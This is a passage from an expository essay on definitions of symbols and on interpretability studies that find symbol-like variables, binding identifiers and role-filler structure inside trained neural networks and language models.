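Adding sensors doesn't automatically solve the problem. Nunes and Antunes (2024), in *Machines of Meaning*, give the example of Shakey, a robot from the early 1970s that sensed its surroundings, built a model of them, and planned actions in response to sentences. But its programmers had worked out by hand how its symbols related to the world. Nunes and Antunes think a machine needs to learn these relations itself, by experiencing situations in which a symbol is relevant to its goals.

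Harnad proposed building symbols up from the senses. A system would keep analog copies of what it sensed, which would let it compare one horse with another. It would also learn to detect the features that distinguish horses from other things, perhaps with a neural network. The name "horse" would get its meaning from this detector. If the system also had a detector for "stripes", it could define a zebra as a horse with stripes and recognise the first one it saw.

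The zebra example shows how a few grounded names could support many others. But the basic names are only as well grounded as their detectors. Naming the activity in the frog's optic tectum, for instance, wouldn't settle what that activity stands for.

### Symbols and their users

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought that a symbol needed an interpreter as well as a referent. *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues, 2021) summarises his view as a three-part relation in which an entity means something to someone. Peirce distinguished symbols from icons, which refer to things by resembling them, and from indices, which have a physical or temporal connection to them. A symbol refers only by agreement. For example, the cotton and ink in a flag do not determine which country it stands for.

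Smoke from a burning house is an index of fire, while a smoke signal is a symbol. Most of the internal states that neuroscientists call representations are probably indices. Activity in area MT depends on motion because of how the brain responds to light, not because people agreed on the connection. The bistable unit's upper state is likewise an index of a flash.

Santoro and colleagues infer that researchers should study how a system behaves with symbols rather than look for a special kind of internal state. The relevant abilities include learning existing conventions, inventing new ones, changing what a symbol means on purpose, and explaining one's reasoning, all of which they treat as matters of degree. Their assessments of the AI of 2021 are out of date, but the tests they suggest are still useful. In one, a team of agents would invent terms to keep its strategy secret from opponents.

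Santoro and colleagues allow an interpreter to reach an agreement internally, so one layer of a network could perhaps interpret another. Two layers trained together do share something like a convention, because another training run might use a different direction for the same information. But they also expect fluent symbol users to know that meanings are conventions they can change. A single layer doesn't meet this standard, even if the whole network does when it uses words.

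Nunes and Antunes define a symbol as a pattern of behaviour that follows a social norm, such as a written word or a gesture. It has no meaning in itself, and each user has to learn what it means. They report that the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguishes symbols in computer science from symbols in language, and considers confusing the two probably one of the biggest terminological confusions in the history of science. In AI, a symbol is often an internal item that a program computes with. A bit in memory can be a symbol in this sense regardless of what it is about, while a symbol in language has to mean something to its users. We therefore can't tell whether a machine uses meaningful symbols from the fact that its program is written in a symbolic language.

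Newell hypothesized that his notion of a symbol included the symbols people use every day. Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, calls this a category error because he thinks structures in the brain are not the same kind of thing as the symbols people create.

Silver and Mitchell (2023) avoid the confusion in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* by using separate terms, "symbol" and "concept". For them, a symbol is a mark, sign or object that refers to a concept. An agent has one pattern of neural activity for the symbol and another for the concept. In the brain recordings they describe, researchers could decode the length of a written word about 100–150 milliseconds after it appeared, but not after 300 milliseconds. They could decode whether the word named a living thing from about 150–200 milliseconds, and other aspects of its meaning later. Activity for the concept was very similar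 whether people saw an English word, a Portuguese word or a picture.

This distinction matters when interpreting a state that recurs whenever a person or a model reads "peach", because the state might correspond to the letters or to the fruit. A picture of a peach or a translation of the word could help decide between them, since both change the mark but keep the concept.

### A discrete identity in the brain

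Some recent definitions again treat the symbol as an internal state. Yang (2026), in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, defines it as "a discrete, scale-invariant categorical identity". A state qualifies if it meets three criteria. It must be one of a set of discrete states rather than a point on a gradient. Its role in computation must not depend on the scale, intensity or sensory modality of the input that produced it. It must also be able to combine with other such states according to a syntax, so that the same symbol can fill different structural roles.

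Yang illustrates the difference with the sum 3.2 + 4.9. A system that represents numbers as continuous magnitudes will give answers scattered around 8.1, with more scatter for larger numbers. Someone who calculates with digits will instead make mistakes such as 7.1, from forgetting to carry, or 81, from losing the decimal point. These errors come from particular steps, so the same kinds occur even when the numbers are ten thousand times larger. A researcher could therefore look for evidence of symbols in a system's mistakes without first finding symbols in its internal activity.

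Yang's best-known evidence comes from single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe. One neuron responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston and to her written and spoken name, but not to other people's faces or names. This fits the first two criteria better than the third, since it doesn't show the neuron's activity combining with anything. For the third, Yang cites research on people and monkeys playing a version of Pac-Man, in which the researchers inferred from behaviour that play breaks down into a few strategies that recur at different points in a sequence. A 2026 study of monkeys by Tian and colleagues provides more direct evidence. They found neurons in the premotor cortex whose activity during a drawing-like task was categorical, stayed the same across effectors and visual contexts, and recurred at different positions in a sequence.

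Yang's criteria don't mention a referent, but testing them may require one. To check whether a cell ignores the difference between a photograph and a spoken name, an experimenter has to know that both refer to the same person. They could instead collect all the inputs that produce the same state and then look for what those inputs have in common. This would work for a state that nobody has a word for, provided the inputs tested were varied enough to include the relevant ones.

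Yang also argues that a symbol can survive representational drift, because its identity doesn't depend on which neurons carry it on a given day. This would require the rest of the brain to keep track of which neurons carry the symbol as they change.

van Gils, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-Coding Bundle Memory*, define symbols as discrete and semantically arbitrary. Part of this is Peirce's point that a symbol could refer to anything if its users agreed. The other part is that symbols can combine freely, even when the result is as contradictory as "a square circle". Researchers can test this freedom to combine inside a system, without consulting its users.

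### The bistable unit under each definition

The table applies the definitions to the unit with its lamp and motor.

| Definition | Does it need a referent? | Does the unit qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol in a physical symbol system | Yes, but it can be inside the machine | No, because it has no expressions |
| Designation relative to a process | Yes, but it can be inside the machine | Yes, its upper state designates the flash for the motor |
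| Notational scheme | No | Yes, once it settles, if no pulse is near the threshold |
| Notational system | Yes | Yes for "motor on" and "motor off", but not for flashes above a certain brightness |
| Harnad's symbol system | Only a possible interpretation | No, because it has no explicit rules or combinations |
| Peirce's symbol | Yes, and an interpreter | No, it is an index |
| Computing symbol | No | Yes, if a program uses it to store a bit |
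| Discrete categorical identity | No | Partly, because it can't combine with anything |

In a notational system, the unit's states can't refer to flashes above a certain brightness because some flashes will be too close to that brightness to classify. The unit partly meets Yang's definition because its two states are discrete and pulses of 3 and 5 both lead to the upper state.

Researchers can test many of these requirements entirely inside a system. They can nudge a state to see whether it returns to where it was, and check whether all the states in a class have the same effects and whether a state keeps its role in a new combination. They can also look for rules that the system stores as tokens. When the referent is internal, they can test designation by changing the number in a memory cell while keeping the pattern that points to it the same. Researchers could run these tests on a language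 model before anyone knows what its states are about.

Other requirements for a symbol depend on how the system is connected to the world. If one unit is connected to a lamp and an identical unit is connected to a smoke detector, the first designates flashes and the second designates smoke. Unambiguous reference and grounding also depend on such connections.

Whether something meets Peirce's requirement depends on its users. If the lamp's owner and a neighbour agree that a running motor means dinner is ready, the motor becomes a symbol for them, even though nothing inside the unit has changed.

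## Symbol-like variables in trained networks

The bistable unit fails the stricter definitions of a symbol mainly because its states can't combine with anything. A variable in a computer program combines freely with other terms, and in the expression x + 1, x plays the same role whether it holds 3 or 300. An equivalent in a neural network would be an internal state that keeps its role while the context determines what it stands for. Researchers have found several candidates in language models and have trained small networks to study when such states develop.

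### Three kinds of attention head

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied how Llama3-70B, an open model, completes simple patterns. Each prompt contained two complete examples and an unfinished third one, such as "cup road cup", "leaf nine leaf", "salt green". This is an ABA pattern, so the next word should be "salt". If the examples were "road cup cup" and "nine leaf leaf", the pattern would be ABB and the next word should be "green". The researchers picked the words at random, so associations between them couldn't help. The model completed 95% of the patterns correctly.

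Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention head solve the task in turn. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third word of each example with the two before it. Their output records the position of the matching word rather than the word itself. A match with the first word gives the label A, and a match with the second gives B. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads collect these labels at the end of the prompt and predict the label of the next word. In the later layers, retrieval heads find the word in the unfinished example that has the predicted label, similar to how a program looks up the value of a variable.

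To find these heads, the researchers ran the model on pairs of prompts and copied a head's output from one run to the other, as in an interchange intervention. In one pair, the first prompt followed ABA and ended with "salt green", while the second followed ABB and ended with "green salt". The correct answer to both is "salt", so copying the output of a head that carried only the answer would change nothing. Copying the label B into the first prompt's run should make the model predict that prompt's second word, "green". Heads with this effect appeared in early layers at the third word of each example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. For the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the pattern the same and swapped only the last two words, so the answers differed. Copying then changed the predicted word mainly in later layers.

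Other tests supported the same account. The symbol abstraction heads drew mostly on the first word of an ABA example and the second word of an ABB example, as the account predicts. When the researchers disabled the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling low-scoring heads in the same layers had this effect only once nearly all the heads were off. The same team later tested 13 models and found similar heads in the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and rarely had symbol abstraction heads.

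The labels aren't perfectly abstract, however. The outputs of the first two kinds of head were most alike when the label was the same, but they were also somewhat alike when the word was. Yang and colleagues suggest this could help explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others.

The symbolic induction heads were also largely the same heads that produce function vectors (r = 0.82). A function vector sums the outputs of a few heads and can carry a task, such as giving opposites, from one prompt to another. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that function vectors depend heavily on the format of the prompt. Vectors for the same task were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. In one test on the word "salty", adding an "opposite" vector from multiple-choice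 prompts mostly made the model more likely to produce an opening bracket.

A separate set of heads grouped prompts by task regardless of format. Adding their output made "sweet" more likely in all the formats tested, but these heads generally had less influence on the answers. A model's most abstract states may therefore not be the ones that most influence its answers. Opiełka and colleagues didn't test ABA patterns, though, and the labels may be less tied to format there.

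### Keeping track of what belongs to whom

Suppose a language model reads that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. To say where Bob lives, it needs to connect each person with the right country. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models do this with binding identifiers, which are vectors that mark the members of a pair. For pair number k,

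state at the entity = f(entity) + b(k)

state at the attribute = g(attribute) + c(k)

where f and g give the vectors for the person and the country, and b(k) and c(k) are the two halves of the identifier. When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose identifier matches Bob's.

Swapping the identifiers should therefore swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two identifiers by averaging over many prompts, then used it to swap the identifiers of France and Thailand. LLaMA-30b's accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because it now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the identifiers of Alice and Bob had the same effect. Swapping both pairs at once should restore the original matches, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same size instead made almost no difference to accuracy.

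The identifiers also work across tasks. On a task with three people and three countries, identifiers taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for the task's own identifiers and 33% for chance. But the model doesn't always use identifiers. Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task where it connected the items directly. Mixtures of two identifiers often work as new identifiers, so they don't form a fixed set. When two identifiers are close together, the model can't tell the pairs apart.

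*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) traced binding information to a subspace that mainly encodes the order of the items in the text. Editing a state within this subspace made the models give an entity a different attribute. So an identifier may stand for something like "the second pair", whatever that pair contains.

This account has problems with longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses two prompts to separate three ways of retrieving an answer. In the first prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the state at the last token from the second run into the first. If that state encodes "the second pair", the model should answer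 "jam". If it encodes "Ann", the answer should be "ale", because that is what Ann loves in the first prompt. If it contains a direct pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie".

All three effects occurred. With 20 groups of items, the order of the groups determined the answer by itself only near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, order explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the other two mechanisms mattered more. A model that combined all three had 95% agreement with the language models' predictions. Feng and Steinhardt used only two or three pairs, which is probably why one identifier per pair seemed to be enough. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* used up to seven, but according to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, order alone predicted the models' behaviour poorly there.

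### When networks develop roles

Pretrained models learn from so much text that it is hard to tell what made them develop these states. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) therefore trained networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. Each prompt had one complete example and the first two tokens of the next. Most of the networks were transformers with the GPT-2 Small architecture.

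The main test swaps the role of the example's third token. For each pattern, Li and Webb averaged the residual stream at that token over 1,000 prompts. Both sets of prompts used the same tokens, so the difference between the averages reflects only the pattern. In a new ABA prompt, they then replaced the state z at this position, in every layer, with

z − e(A) + e(B)

where e(A) is the ABA average and e(B) the ABB average. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gives exactly the answer that the other pattern requires.

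| What varied | Less diverse training | More diverse training |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | Close to 100% from 500 tokens |
| Patterns, with 100 tokens | 5% with two | 95% with ten |
| Training examples | Near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Tokens tied to one role | Near 0% if all were | 98% if none were |

The networks with very few training examples failed on new prompts, so their low flip rates aren't surprising. The other cases are more informative, because those networks answered new prompts correctly without a role that the researchers could swap. When half the vocabulary appeared only as A and the other half only as B, a network could succeed by learning which tokens had which role. When Li and Webb reversed these assignments, networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed, while those with larger vocabularies still succeeded.

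Low diversity may delay roles rather than prevent them. Li and Webb measured most of these flip rates when a network first reached 95% accuracy. With 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate rose sharply if training continued long after that. With 50 tokens, a much smaller transformer already had a flip rate of 96% when its accuracy levelled off, whereas the standard one was still at 0%.

The architecture made little difference. The researchers removed three features of the transformer that seemed useful for symbols, one at a time, and flip rates stayed at about 90% or higher. They then trained multilayer perceptrons, plain networks without attention, and all five runs reached 100%, though they needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer. In a separate task that required binding entities to attributes, the perceptron and the transformer both reached 100%.

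The transformers trained from scratch had symbol abstraction heads, but they applied the pattern differently from Llama3-70B. They kept the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate subspaces and then rotated the state if the pattern required it, instead of using symbolic induction and retrieval heads. The rotation put the correct token where the output layer could read it. Li and Webb checked this by training probes on one pattern and testing them on the other. In the first five layers, the probes identified which token had role A, and from the eighth layer on, they identified which token was the right answer. Nobody yet knows how the perceptrons do the task.

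A flip rate of 100% shows that the network has a state for the pattern that doesn't depend on the tokens. With only two patterns, though, this state could be a single switch with one setting for ABA and another for ABB. That would be a fairly limited variable, closer to the bistable unit than to the x in x + 1. The result with ten patterns is better evidence of a richer variable.

### Who chases whom

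Switches and identifiers are enough for short patterns and pairs, but a sentence needs several roles at once. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same verb, so we can leave it out. Suppose the vector for cats is (1, 2) and the vector for dogs is (3, 1). If a network added them, both sentences would give (4, 3), which doesn't show who is chasing whom.

Paul Smolensky proposed a solution in 1990 called the tensor product representation. It also gives each role a vector, such as (1, 1) for the subject and (1, −1) for the object. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector to get a small table. Binding cats to the subject role gives a table with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), and binding dogs to the object role gives one with rows (3, −3) and (1, −1). We then add the tables together.

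| Sentence | Plain sum | Sum of the bound pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (4, 3) | Rows (4, −2) and (3, 1) |
| Dogs chase cats | (4, 3) | Rows (4, 2) and (3, −1) |

The bound versions differ, and we can recover each word from them. In the first sentence, half the sum of each row gives the subject. The results are (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and (1, 2) is the vector for cats. Half the difference within each row gives the object, (3, 1), which is dogs. Both calculations are linear, so a network could easily do them. The recovery is exact only if the role vectors are linearly independent, so adding a role for the verb would require role vectors with at least three dimensions.

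### Replacing a network's states with an equation

Smolensky proposed tensor products as a way to build symbolic structure into networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether ordinary networks develop this structure by themselves. Their method, DISCOVER, approximates a network's internal state as

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

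where fᵢ is the vector for a filler, rᵢ is the vector for its role and ⊗ is the multiplication in the example above. W and b stretch, turn and shift the result to fit the network's state space. The researchers choose the fillers and roles, and training finds the numbers that bring E closest to the network's own states. They then put E in place of those states and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right output.

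The first tests used networks that copy, reverse or rearrange lists of up to six letters. When the role was a letter's position counted from both ends of the list, the approximations kept average accuracy at 97.3% or higher in all 12 combinations of four architectures and three tasks. They worked poorly when every letter had the same role, as expected for tasks that depend on order. Giving every letter the same role worked well in networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

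This pattern suggests that the method can't fit every possible encoding. For example, if a network's states have this structure with roles counted from the left, then subtracting the state for QS from the state for QMZ and adding the state for VS must give the state for VMZ. Most ways of encoding lists would break that rule.

McCoy and colleagues next studied the state that each of seven language models forms at the full stop after a sentence or list. They trained a decoder to reconstruct the preceding words from this state, then gave it the approximation of the state instead. For simple sentences with a subject, verb and object, the decoder was right every time. For more complex sentences, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammar, so the state seems to record mainly word order.

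A separate decoder can't show what the language model itself uses. The researchers therefore replaced the states of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with approximations for the whole input at every layer, then let the model produce its answer. On six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal when the roles were designed for each task. In the best approximations, the state at each token also included the earlier tokens and their roles.

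They also edited individual parts of the structure. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model normally answers −14. Subtracting the bound vector for 3 and adding the one for 8 should change the answer to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. In "the economists stopped the polite tourists", they moved "polite" from the object to the subject, so that the model behaved as if it had read about polite economists. Accuracy averaged 0.903 across 31 kinds of edit. Editing the state at a word was usually enough to change that word. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well unless they edited other tokens too, which suggests that information about structure is spread over the sentence.

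A network could pass many of these tests without combining roles and fillers systematically. It might have one vector for "cats as subject" and an unrelated vector for "cats as object". To test for this, McCoy and colleagues withheld certain pairs, such as the letter C in third place, while fitting the equation, then tested it on lists that contained them. If the network stored each pair separately, the other pairs would not help predict the missing ones. With three unseen pairs, the best strategy would be to guess their order, which is right one time in six. The approximations did much better than guessing in nearly all cases. The exceptions were transformers that rearranged lists and GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic.

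The withheld pairs had appeared in the networks' own training data, so the test shows that the networks' states are systematic, but not that the networks could handle a new combination. In earlier work by other researchers, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" was only ever the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may shape compositional states only for combinations that appear in the training data.

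### How much the approximation shows

In these experiments, the researchers had to supply the roles and fillers. They justify this by saying they wanted to know how networks represent structure, not which features they represent. Supplying the roles is reasonable for arithmetic, where they are obvious, but much harder for ordinary conversation. An earlier version of the method learned its own roles for a recurrent network, but nobody has done the same for a large language model on open-ended text.

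A good fit with one set of roles also doesn't prove that the network uses those roles. If a network records only how far each letter is from the left, an equation with positions counted from both ends can still fit it perfectly by ignoring the distance from the right. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that some role-filler structure fits. Several other schemes for encoding symbols in vectors are special cases of their equation, so the results don't show which of these schemes a network uses.

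The equation also doesn't describe how a network arrives at its states. Most networks have no operation that computes a tensor product, and McCoy and colleagues don't suggest that they do. Li and Webb's networks completed the same patterns as Llama3-70B in a different way. Two networks could likewise match the same equation but work very differently.

Even so, the edits are strong evidence that the structure affects behaviour. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang (2026) adds a different kind of support by using tensor products to derive versions of linear probes, sparse autoencoders, activation patching and word analogies that performed about as well as the standard ones. If networks do bind fillers to roles, that would help explain why such different methods all work to some degree.

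### Do networks need symbols?

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs", and that symbols explain why. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, reply that abilities like this alone no longer show that human minds work with symbols, because networks without built-in symbols can also combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce original sentences and learn rules from a few examples. Modern networks do these things about as well as people when researchers judge both by the same standards. For example, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that appeared nowhere in its training data.

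Griffiths and colleagues still think symbols are useful for describing the problems that minds and networks solve. The networks learned from language, code and mathematics, and their success probably depends on these being symbolic systems. They think new evidence is needed to determine whether symbols also describe the steps by which a mind or network solves those problems.

The argument by Griffiths and colleagues is weaker if the networks do contain symbols, because symbolic behaviour would then still occur together with symbols. They do not rule this out, and two of the group, McCoy and Webb, have since published some of the best evidence for it.

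McCoy and colleagues take a middle position, that networks approximate symbol systems without fully becoming them. They note that their edits usually worked but sometimes failed, and that the decoder for complex sentences did better with the approximation than with the real states. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, its accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.96. They interpret this as the equation giving a clean version of a structure that is only approximate in the model. But I would expect a similar improvement simply because the equation receives the correct words and roles directly, so it can restore information that the model's state has lost. The failed edits are ambiguous too, since a poor choice of roles by the researchers would also lower the score.

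### Which requirements these states meet

These variables most clearly meet the criterion of designation, in Newell's sense. The label A gives later heads access to "salt" in one prompt and "cup" in another, much as an address gives a program access to whatever number is in a memory cell. The referent changes with context, but in simple cases the label has only one at a time, which is all Goel's version of unambiguity requires.

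The evidence for combination is also fairly good. Researchers can move "polite" from one role to another, and the model processes it as the same word in a new place. This is close to Yang's (2026) requirement that a symbol can fill different structural roles.

It is more doubtful that these variables are discrete. The labels keep traces of particular words, and binding identifiers lie in a continuous space where nearby identifiers are easy to confuse. Researchers could test for discreteness by gradually moving a word's state from "subject" to "object". If the model's answer changed abruptly, and small disturbances on either side of that change had no effect, the two roles would behave like separate characters in a notation. A gradual change would suggest that they are regions on a continuum.

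These networks probably don't meet Harnad's requirement for explicit rules. The role-swapping experiments show that a network can have a state for the current pattern, but the procedure for applying that pattern is in the weights, not in a string of tokens that the network could rewrite. The experiments also don't test whether the networks can create and modify arbitrary expressions, as Newell and Simon required.

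None of the swaps depends on a link to the outside world. Li and Webb's networks learned only from arbitrary tokens such as "tok13" and "tok49", which refer to nothing, yet the researchers could identify their roles, exchange them and predict the result.
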